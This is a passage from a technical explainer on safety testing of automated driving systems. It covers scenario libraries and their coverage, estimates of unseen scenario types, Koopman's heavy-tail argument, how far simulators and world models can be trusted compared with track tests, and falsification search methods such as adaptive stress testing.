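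Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their cluster in road type, movements and roadworks. Four of the 20 ended in a collision before any adjustment. All four had roadworks, and the simulated driver often hit the traffic cones. In 14 of the other 16, the adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles. Only 4% of the crashes involved roadworks, so 20 scenarios drawn at random would probably have included one at most. Choosing one from each cluster gave three with roadworks, and the model added roadworks to a fourth by mistake.

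However, a scenario based on a real crash can differ greatly from it. For one cluster, the records contained no useful information about the incident, so the model generated a plausible but fictional crash. It also replaced events that the simulator could not reproduce. Testers therefore have to check a scenario against the original report before claiming that it really happened.

Hodge and colleagues gave language models more freedom. They tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about cars. One model wrote layouts, and a second criticised them. If the robot performed poorly on a layout, the program prompted for similar ones. Otherwise, it prompted for something new. The researchers compared 512 of these scenarios with two random sets of the same size, running each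 scenario 50 times.

The robot completed the task less often in the AI-written scenarios. Its typical score in them was higher than in the random ones, but its worst scores were much lower, so the models had produced some very hard layouts among many easy ones. The models also tended to produce similar scenarios. The researchers gave them descriptions of recent scenarios to counter this, but the two lowest-scoring layouts were still an original and its revision. Counting failures therefore overstates how many different problems such a method has found.

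Search algorithms can also find varied scenarios. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared a search that starts from conflicts between vehicles with Legend, a generator that works from crash reports. Legend found 11 types of collision before it levelled off, while the search found between 12 and 14 in each run. Koopman expects AI-generated data to help with some unusual combinations of ordinary things but doubts it will be enough, because the models that produce it are themselves statistical.

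### How Waymo built its library

Waymo's collision avoidance testing programme combines most of these sources. Its engineers describe a conflict by the types of road user involved, where each one starts and ends, the traffic controls, the road features and the manoeuvres. They list the possible combinations of these and discard those that lie outside the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. Then they compare the list with human crash data to check that it includes every known type of crash.

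Next, the engineers decide which details to vary. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, Kusano and colleagues expect the same outcome whether the road has two, three, four or five lanes in that direction, so the library needs only one version. Parked vehicles that block the view could change the result, so the engineers include scenes with and without them. Without such choices, the library would be unmanageable. Including every possible appearance of the objects might by itself make it hundreds or thousands of times larger.

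When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco and central Phoenix, the engineers kept the scenarios that applied in both settings and looked for what was new. Their recorded drives showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs, and scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often. The engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

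Waymo ran about 13,000 scenarios for the new areas, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It then checked the library against its own test drives. Engineers reviewed 419 events in which the test driver had taken over, another road user had started the conflict, and a simulation predicted a collision. The library did not cover 106 of these events (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for all 106.

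Kusano and colleagues correctly see the result as confirmation that the library already covered most conflicts. But the software was heading for a collision in each of these events, and the library had no scenario for a quarter of them, despite being built with years of data and a systematic method. The 25% does not apply to ordinary driving, where most situations are easier and more familiar. It also does not show how complete the library became after the additions. Waymo would need to review a fresh set of events to find that out.

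The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so Waymo can use them to compare one release with the next but not to calculate a crash rate.

### Linking libraries across countries

Few organisations can record traffic everywhere their customers might drive. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe European efforts to connect existing libraries, most of which cover one region or country and use their own formats. The European Union project SUNRISE developed a "federation layer", a common interface for searching several libraries at once. A tester describes an ODD and receives matching scenarios, and each library stays with its owner.

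A successor project, SYNERGIES, is extending the system. In mid-2025 it was developing measures of how well a selection of scenarios covers an ODD, and tools for recording a search so that others can repeat it. Its aim is to let testers use the linked libraries as if they were a single European collection.

Linking libraries works well for filling regional gaps. A developer whose cars have never driven in snow can get scenarios from a country where it snows. Linking does less to fill gaps that all the libraries share. If the scenes in every library were chosen by searching for hard braking, combining ten libraries still leaves out cars that should have braked and did not. Frequencies are also hard to combine, because a cut-in that is common on German motorways may be rare elsewhere.

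### Measuring coverage

The owner of a scenario library can judge whether it is large enough by measuring coverage, which is how much of the range of relevant situations its tests include. The simplest approach is to list the quantities that can vary and count the combinations. Ten parameters with five possible values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million combinations. At one second per simulation, running them all would take almost four months, and adding an eleventh parameter would extend that to more than a year and a half. Liu and Feng argue that this rapid growth, together with the rarity of dangerous events, is the root of the long-tail problem in self-driving.

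Engineers can save most of that effort by testing pairs. Pairwise coverage requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of every other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations. One test covers 45 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed. Some overlap is unavoidable, but a few dozen tests are enough.

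The saving depends on one or two factors causing most failures. Suppose instead that a system misses a pedestrian only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. Ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three values, and a single test covers 120 of them, so forty tests cover at most 4,800, less than a third, and could easily miss this combination. Koopman's worker with the portable stop sign is such a case.

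Pairwise tests can also miss failures between the chosen values. For the cut-in, five evenly spaced gaps would be 8, 21, 34, 47 and 60 metres. None of them falls between 15.8 and 16.8 metres, the only range where the two systems' results differed in that example. Testing more combinations also doesn't cover a parameter that nobody listed.

De Gelder and colleagues measure coverage with tags instead, which are labels such as "a slower vehicle" or "a vehicle to the left". For a set of tags and scenario categories, they calculate

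coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all tag–category pairs) / (n × number of pairs),

where N is the number of scenarios with that tag in that category and n is the number required. Having 1,000 examples of one pair therefore cannot make up for having none of another. The motorway data reached 100% for n = 10, so each of the 180 pairs had at least ten scenarios. But the 18 tags described only the types, positions and movements of vehicles. None of them concerned the weather, so the full score says nothing about rain.

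The researchers also calculated that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, either no other vehicle was doing anything that matched the ten categories, or there was no other vehicle at all. They point out that adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. This check helps find neglected parts of a recording, but as this example shows, a broad new category can raise the percentage without adding any new driving.

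Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that predefined tags cannot reveal a kind of scenario that nobody has thought of. They use a neural network to group similar scenarios automatically. This reduces the reliance on experts but does not remove it, because groups formed from vehicles' positions and speeds cannot reflect the weather.

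Roßberg and colleagues decide when they have enough data by using the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. They add an imaginary category, assign it a probability, and calculate how many scenarios they would need to collect to see it and all the known categories. It takes about 30,000 scenarios to be 95% confident of seeing one category that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, by the same rule of three that applies to crash-free miles. It takes about 76,000 to see all of 100 equally rare categories with the same confidence, so dividing traffic more finely requires more data. The method's weak point is that the analyst has to choose the imaginary category's probability.

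### Estimating the share of unseen types

The Good–Turing formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs no such guess. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type that has never occurred in the data. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it as

unseen share ≈ N₁ / N,

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the total number of encounters. If a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters and 150 types occur only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 1.5%.

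The reason is that 150 of the 10,000 encounters in the log are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new if it had come last. The next real encounter should be new about as often, or roughly 1.5% of the time.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- Future encounters come from the same mix of situations as the logged ones. A new city or season breaks this assumption.
- The encounters are independent. One street festival can produce 40 similar scenes, which count as 40 encounters but provide much less information.
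- The log is a random sample. If engineers save only the scenes that look interesting, the result applies only to scenes of that sort.
- The labels are correct. If 100 familiar scenes each receive a unique label by mistake, the estimate rises by a full percentage point.

The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides encounters into types. Under de Gelder and colleagues' ten categories, every type occurs many times and the unseen share is zero. If every difference in speed made a new type, every encounter would be unique and the unseen share would be 100%. A type is useful if the ADS can be expected to handle all its members in the same way.

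Engineers may not have properly tested a type that has occurred only once, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the calculation to types with fewer examples than a required minimum. Under the same theory, types seen exactly once account for about 2N₂/N of future encounters, where N₂ is the number of types seen twice. If 60 types in the example occurred twice, that adds 1.2 percentage points, so about 2.7% of future encounters would be of types with at most one example in the log.

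None of these percentages measures danger. The unseen 1.5% might be harmless oddities, or it might include scenarios that could cause a fatal crash. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the areas in ISO 21448's diagram of known and unknown scenarios also represent numbers of scenarios, not risk, and developers must use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough.

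### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Even a small share of unseen situations can be hard to reduce. Koopman illustrated this in 2018 with two imaginary cars. Once per million miles, each car meets an unsafe surprise, a situation that its developers did not anticipate and that it handles dangerously. Both cars drive a billion test miles, and the developers fix every surprise they find.

| | Car with 100 kinds of surprise | Car with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
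|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds found | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Rate after the fixes | Close to zero | One per 1.01 million miles |

The first car meets each kind of surprise about ten times, and the chance that testing misses even one kind is less than 1%. The second car meets the same number of surprises, but nearly every one is of a new kind. Fixing them removes about 1,000 kinds and leaves 99,000, so the car is hardly any safer. Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, because a huge number of rare events together make up a large share of the total.

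For the second car, a growing library is a misleading sign of progress. The developers add 1,000 scenarios and the new software passes them all, but the rate of surprises on the road falls by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that, when hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any company could afford, even if all the evidence from known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

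The arithmetic is correct, but the two cases are deliberately extreme. In real traffic, some kinds of surprise are presumably much more common than others. Early testing would then find the common ones and bring quick improvement, while later testing would bring less and less. Koopman's argument does not determine how soon that slowdown comes or how much risk remains when it does.

### Ways of dealing with the tail

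One reply is that a repair can fix more than the case that prompted it. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path does not need separate training for sofas, ladders and cows. If each of the 1,000 repairs in Koopman's second case also fixed 49 related kinds of surprise, they would remove half of all surprises. Koopman partly agrees, writing in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But he now warns that retraining may not fix even the original problem, citing a news report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

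Another reply is that a car can be cautious without understanding what it sees. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. Something seemed wrong, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash. If an ADS could recognise 90% of surprises as unusual and respond safely, the rate of unsafe surprises would fall by 90% in both of his cases, however many kinds there were, which is a major advantage over fixing one kind at a time. But machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these situations, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure will block traffic and may be hit from behind.

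Koopman also considers using remote staff a reasonable solution, provided that the car recognizes when it needs help and the assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and rarely makes mistakes. A sudden event such as a power cut could cause many cars to request help at once. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that the combination of software, caution and human help copes well with most surprises in its present cities, but it does not show how many kinds of surprise remain.

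### What data would settle the question

A tester could use a log of surprises to distinguish Koopman's two cases long before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. If there were 100 possible kinds, about 63 would have appeared, about 37 of them exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share would be 37%. If there were 100,000 possible kinds, almost all 100 surprises would be different, and the estimate would be close to 100%. Ten million miles would be too few, because even with only 100 possible kinds, there is a 63% chance that a car's first ten surprises would all be different.

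Waymo's fleet now drives 100 million miles in about six months. The log would need to include surprises that ended harmlessly, whether through luck, caution or remote help, because there are too few crashes to rely on alone. It would also need to include old kinds of surprise even after the software has been fixed to handle them, for example by running the earlier software on new recordings. Otherwise, successful fixes would remove the repeats that distinguish the first case from the second.

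The hardest part would be deciding which surprises are of the same kind. The 46 vehicles that left parking spaces and driveways in Waymo's review could count as one kind that occurred 46 times, which would suggest the first case, or as 46 kinds that occurred once each, which would suggest the second. Engineers could settle this by repairing the software using half of the events and then running it on the other half. If it handled those as well, the events would be the same kind for practical purposes. If it still crashed, each would need its own repair.

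## Running scenarios in simulation, and how far the results can be trusted

Developers run most of a library's scenarios in simulation. If a simulated car hits a simulated pedestrian, the fault may lie in the ADS or in the simulator's model of the road, the sensors, the car or the pedestrian.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They distinguish two ways these differences can mislead a tester. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world creates false confidence, because the car passes tests it would fail on the road, while a harder one creates false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults the car does not have.

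### One scenario, step by step

A simulator advances in small steps of time, often a tenth of a second. Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, describe how they connected the scenario language Scenic to a simulator and to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Scenic picks the starting positions and speeds and controls the other road users. It gives Autoware only a starting point and a destination, and Autoware makes all the driving decisions. For the cut-in from the earlier example, each step of a full simulation would go roughly like this:

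1. The scenario program decides what the other car does next, such as drifting further into the test car's lane at 20 m/s.
2. The simulator works out what the test car's cameras and lidar would detect from its current position.
3. The driving software interprets these data, plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes.
4. A model of the vehicle calculates how the car responds, given its weight, its tyres and the road surface.
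5. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, checks for a collision and starts again.

Small timing errors can change the outcome, since each tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the gap the car needs. Delays occur if the sensor data reach the software one step late, or if the software runs more slowly on the car's computer than on the laboratory computer.

### What each kind of simulation leaves out

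Few simulations include all five steps in full. Engineers have to choose what controls the other road users and what information the driving software receives, and each choice leaves something out.

| Choice | How it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: pure replay | The software processes a recorded drive, and its commands change nothing | The consequences of its own decisions |
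| Traffic: recorded road users, free test car | The test car obeys the software, while everyone else repeats the recording | Other people's reactions |
| Traffic: reacting road users | Models of drivers and pedestrians respond to the test car | Any behaviour that the models lack |
| Input: planner only | The software receives the exact position of every object | Mistakes and delays in detecting objects |
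| Input: full sensor simulation | The software receives artificial camera images and lidar data | Whatever the sensor models get wrong |

Pure replay lets an engineer check whether the software detects a pedestrian, but not whether braking for the pedestrian would have worked. Checking the second requires closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what happens next.

A closed loop with recorded traffic can still produce crashes that would not happen on a real road. Suppose a human driver passed a parked van at a steady speed, with another car 16 metres behind. In the simulation, the more cautious ADS brakes at 2 m/s² when it detects the van. After four seconds, it is 16 metres behind where the human driver would have been, and the recorded car runs into the back of it. A real driver would have slowed down. Recorded traffic can also hide bad driving. If someone in the recording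 braked to let the original car merge, that person brakes in the simulation too, however badly the ADS merges.

This limitation affects some of the newest tools. NVIDIA's open-source simulator, AlpaSim, runs the driving software, sensor images, traffic and vehicle physics as separate programs, so researchers can replace any of them. But *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry in AlpaSim's 2026 driving challenge, notes that the other road users in its track of the challenge just repeat their recorded movements.

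Planner-only simulation is faster, but it misses many of the failures that testers are looking for. The perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing would have passed every such test, because the simulator would have supplied the positions of the people. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. The simple ones supplied exact positions and used simplified vehicle physics. The two kinds of simulator gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and both simulators found a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios.

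The paper is inconsistent about which kind of error was more common. Its text says that the simple simulators mostly missed failures, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that false alarms were more common. Two other results show that missed failures were a serious problem in either case. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulators and reran them in the detailed ones, where 20% of the pedestrian-crossing scenarios and 16% of the motorway lane-change scenarios failed. They also searched for dangerous cut-ins using only the simple simulator, in six attempts of about 600 tests each. No failure from these searches was confirmed in the detailed simulator. When they searched with the detailed simulator, they found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

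Even in a detailed simulator, artificial images can cause a driving system that works on real roads to fail. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared a system's behaviour on a real road with its behaviour in two simulations of the same drive. With the simulator's standard graphics, the system never completed the route. With images reconstructed from real camera recordings, it completed every run and stayed closer to the path it had taken in reality. These results are preliminary.

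### Reconstructed and generated worlds

Reconstruction is one of two recent ways to make simulated sensor data more realistic. Software builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from a recorded drive, then renders the view from wherever the test car goes. AlpaSim launched with about 900 such scenes, each 20 seconds long.

A reconstruction is accurate only near the original route, because the recording contains little information about how the scene looks from elsewhere. According to *Argus* (2026), AlpaSim therefore keeps the test car within 4 metres of the recorded path on each side. An American traffic lane is about 3.6 metres wide, so a single lane change uses most of the room on that side. This significantly limits tests of emergencies, in which the car may have to swerve.

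The other approach is a learned world model, a neural network that generates what the sensors would detect next, given what they have just detected and what the car does. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's path, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected.

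World models could help most with the edge cases that recordings lack, such as Koopman's worker with the portable stop sign. Waymo also says that, unlike reconstructions, its model stays realistic when the car leaves the recorded route. However, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

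Researchers outside the companies have tested openly available models instead, and the results are a reason not to judge these models by how their videos look. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) gave two driving world models, Vista and Epona, the same 400 starting clips. They commanded a manoeuvre for each clip, such as a left curve or a stop, and measured what the car in the generated video did.

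| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time for which that average stayed within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. Some of the measured position error comes from the measuring tool, which was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real video, but neither model is accurate enough for the cut-in. With a gap of 15.8 metres, the test car needs about 2.4 seconds to react and slow to the other car's speed, and Vista's position error would exceed 1.8 metres before then. Epona's would stay within 1.8 metres for that long, but could still be larger than the one-metre difference between the two systems in the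 earlier example. Waymo's model is newer and may be far better, but an outsider would need similar measurements to judge it.

World models may be least reliable in crashes, because their training data contain so few. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that a model trained mostly on routine driving can replace an impending collision with a harmless outcome while the video still looks convincing. For example, it might show the other driver stopping in time. This gives testers false confidence in the situations where they most need a correct answer. Training on videos of real accidents helps, but a model that generates too many crashes would reward needless braking. The usual measures of video quality may not reveal either problem. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) found that these measures correlate poorly with people's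 judgements of whether the physics looks right.

A world model could also leave out small details, such as the foot of a stop sign's pole or the thin leash on Koopman's dog, or change them from one frame to the next, and engineers have no real scene to compare them with. If the car fails in a generated scene, the result is still useful because engineers can judge whether the scene is plausible. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model may have removed the danger.

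### From simulation to the track

The most direct way to check a simulator is to repeat its tests with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in an early experiment with a Lincoln saloon running Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted.

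The researchers simulated 1,294 versions and counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven versions to test on the track with a pedestrian dummy. In simulation, two of the seven had been unsafe, two clearly safe, and three safe but close to unsafe. They ran each version several times, 23 runs in total.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Same result |
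|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Safe, including borderline | 15 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |

The simulation was useful for choosing track tests, since the versions that were unsafe in simulation produced five of the six unsafe track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The percentages are very uncertain. Even if the runs were independent, a result of five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 91%. The simulation was also far off for the one version that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

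Fremont and colleagues listed several possible causes of such mismatches:

- **Starting conditions.** Errors in satellite positioning could put the car in a slightly different place.
- **Movement.** The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully account for the uphill slope. On the track, someone also had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.
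- **Sensor data.** The simulated lidar produced fewer points, and the camera images were artificial.
- **Computer speed.** Apollo ran on different hardware in the car and in the laboratory.

The track runs also differed greatly, with the closest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five repeats of one version. In five runs of the same simulation, the car also took noticeably different paths, although the simulator itself was deterministic. The variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A single simulated run and a single track run may therefore disagree even if the simulator is accurate, and testers need several of each to distinguish simulator error from ordinary variation between runs.

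Track tests were also slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half-day on about 25 runs. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, running each of Waymo's 13,000 scenarios once would take more than 2,000 hours.

Both Apollo and the simulator date from around 2019, so the percentages do not describe current tools. More recent comparisons cover more driving but measure different things. *Sim2Val* (2025) used events from real test drives, such as junctions, bends and stops. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording, and then the driving software took over for eight seconds. The researchers compared measurements from the real and simulated drives, including how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it came to others.

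They then used the simulator to get more information out of limited road testing. Suppose that the simulated and real measurements have a correlation of ρ. Engineers can run many extra simulations, see whether the events they drove for real were unusually easy or hard, and correct the road result accordingly. With plenty of simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to

(1 − ρ²) × its original value.

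NVIDIA reports variance reductions of up to 83% with AlpaSim, which requires a correlation of at least 0.91 between simulated and real results. An 83% reduction is equivalent to driving almost six times as many real events. A major advantage over simulation alone is that the real drives correct for the simulator's average error. But the events were ordinary ones, so the result shows that simulation can closely match normal driving, not that it can predict crashes.

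*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) comes closer to testing dangerous situations. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, tested six versions of its driving software both in a learned world model and in real vehicles. The simulation ranked the versions in the same order as the road tests did for hazardous lane changes and for braking too late, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. This is the best recent evidence in these sources that a world model can predict which software drives better. But with only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also evaluated its own simulator.

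### Validating a simulator for a stated use

A simulator can rank versions of a self-driving system correctly and still be too inaccurate for other purposes. If it produced half as many crashes as the real world for every version, the ranking would be correct, but an unsafe car could pass a test that limits the crash rate. Engineers therefore validate a simulator for a stated use, as some approval rules now require, rather than declaring it realistic in general.

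A developer who wants to use simulated cut-ins as pass-or-fail tests, drawing on the recommendations of Lambertenghi and colleagues, would first state that purpose and the software version, speeds, weather and roads it covers. The developer would then decide how much error is acceptable. If one metre of gap separates a good system from a bad one, the simulator's error has to be smaller than one metre. Next, the developer would run the same cut-ins in simulation and on a track, choosing cases that were not used to adjust the simulator, and count false passes separately from false failures. A change to the software, the sensors or the simulator may make some of these comparisons out of date.

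The purpose determines what the developer has to compare. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, accepts virtual tests in which the car detects everything perfectly, if physical tests support the model. This is reasonable for checking how a car steers and brakes under the programme's own procedure, but not for checking whether it notices a pedestrian.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of five levels for world models. At the first level, the video only has to look plausible. At the second, the simulated world has to respond to the car's actions. At the third, it has to be accurate under stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and give no results outside those limits. At the fourth, engineers must be able to tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure. At the fifth, good results in simulation have to predict good results in reality. Nobody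 has yet applied the ladder in full, but it shows why plausible video is not enough.

Much published research leaves out the most important comparison, that of safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or object detection, but only 34 reported safety outcomes. Some simulation methods have only been checked against other simulators, and two simulators can agree because they share the same mistake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, reported a strong correlation with an established simulation benchmark but explicitly did not claim one with real driving.

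### Why ordinary driving is not enough

A simulator that matches plentiful data from real driving can still be wrong about emergencies. Suppose that, in the cut-in, the real car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², but the simulator allows 8. With a 30-metre gap, the car needs only 2.2 m/s², so the simulation matches reality. It would also match thousands of hours of normal traffic, in which drivers rarely brake hard. The error matters when the gap is short. The simulated car can stop in time with a gap of 13.8 metres, but the real one needs 15.8, so at 14 or 15 metres the ADS would pass the simulated test and crash on the road.

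Other things besides tyres also behave differently in an emergency. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared extreme manoeuvres in simulation and in a real vehicle. The simulated vehicle had 3.5 to 11 times the peak sideways acceleration of the real one but leaned only about a tenth as much. Higher speed in the simulation may explain some of the extra acceleration, but the extra acceleration should have made the vehicle lean more. Finding this defect required comparing the simulation with the real measurements.

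Accuracy at a few validated points does not guarantee accuracy between them, because an automated driving system that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most were inconsistent in this way.

The remedy is to run some of the track comparisons close to the limit. If simulation and track agreed in all of 60 independent runs, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 5% for situations like those tested. Sixty runs would take about two days at the pace of the 2020 experiment. But agreement on 60 cut-ins on a dry motorway is little evidence that simulation and track would agree about a pedestrian at dusk, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of conflict in which a simulated pass counts as evidence of safety.

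## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Once a simulator is accurate enough, testers can use it to search for failures and to estimate how often they would occur in real traffic. In the search, they look for any scenario within the ODD in which the ADS breaks a stated safety requirement. Engineers call this falsification, because a single such scenario disproves the claim that the system always meets the requirement.

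The cut-in example shows why the answers differ. The test car crashes whenever the gap is below 15.8 metres, so if a tester spreads the runs evenly over gaps from 8 to 60 metres, 15% of the runs end in a crash. In traffic, the crash rate depends on how often drivers cut in that closely. If one cut-in in 100,000 is that close, the car crashes once per 100,000 cut-ins, and if one in 100 is, the rate is a thousand times higher. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) explains more generally that evenly spread tests measure the size of the dangerous region, while a crash rate weights each point in that region by its probability.

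Engineers who estimate a crash rate from random samples still need to search for failures, because the samples can miss rare faults. Ten million cut-ins drawn at random from traffic would include about 100 crashes if the rate were one in 100,000, and short gaps might cause all of them. A software fault that engineers could fix in an afternoon might cause only one crash in 100 million cut-ins, and the sample would then have a 90% chance of including none of those crashes.

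A guided search that finds no failures also provides no failure rate. If 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from traffic all end safely, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 for the failure rate. The rule doesn't apply to 1,000 runs of a guided search, because the program chooses each run based on earlier ones. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than mathematical proof can, but generally cannot prove that failures are absent.

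### How a search program finds a failure

A falsification program repeats four steps:

1. **Propose.** It picks a value for each quantity in the logical scenario, such as a gap of 30 metres.
2. **Simulate.** It runs the resulting concrete scenario with the ADS in closed loop.
3. **Score.** It measures how close the run came to breaking the requirement. For collisions, the score can be the smallest distance between the two cars.
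4. **Propose again.** It uses the scores so far to pick new values, and continues until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

The score helps the search choose which scenarios to try next. In the cut-in, a 30-metre gap leaves 14.2 metres between the cars at their closest, and a 20-metre gap leaves 4.2 metres. Both runs are passes, but the cars came closer with the shorter gap, so it makes sense to try even shorter ones.

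Search methods differ mainly in the fourth step. Random search ignores the scores and draws new values each time, so a misleading score can't affect it. It is a useful baseline for other methods. If 1% of the scenarios in the range fail, 300 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but the same chance requires 3 million runs if only one in a million fails.

Evolutionary search runs a population of, say, 20 scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failure, mixes their values and adds small random changes. A scenario with a short gap and another with a wet road may produce one with both. The method works well when many quantities vary at once, but it takes many runs, and the population tends to fill up with near-copies of a single failure. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) reports that AV-Fuzzer, an evolutionary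 search tool, exposed an average of 50 failures in 1,000 simulations.

Bayesian optimisation uses fewer runs but does more calculation between them. It fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untested combination of values, the model predicts the score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then runs a combination whose predicted score is close to failure or very uncertain. This suits detailed simulators, in which a run can take several minutes. It works best when only a handful of quantities vary, because a few dozen runs in a very large space leave the scores of almost all combinations uncertain.

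Both guided methods rely on the score changing smoothly. The earlier hypothetical ADS handles gaps of 16 and 30 metres but fails at 22, where low sun catches the other car's rear window. Runs at 21 and 24 metres might show no sign of this failure. A guided search would move towards the lower scores at gaps below 15.8 metres, where it would find many crashes that braking could not prevent, and miss the one fault that engineers could fix.

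### Adaptive stress testing

Many dangerous situations unfold over several seconds, so a few fixed numbers can't describe them. A pedestrian may hesitate, turn back and set off again while the errors in the car's sensor readings change from moment to moment. A five-second scene divided into tenths of a second has 50 steps, and with only three options at each step, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible sequences.

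Adaptive stress testing searches these sequences for the most probable one that ends in a failure. A learning program plays against the car. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. It also needs a model of how probable each disturbance x is in the current situation s. Lee and colleagues' objective is to

maximise Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

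The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which suits learning programs because they collect rewards one step at a time. The sequence with the largest sum also has the largest product. At each step, the program receives the logarithm of that step's probability. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed a failure if it ends safely. If the difference between bonus and penalty is large enough, the program puts finding any failure ahead of finding a likely one.

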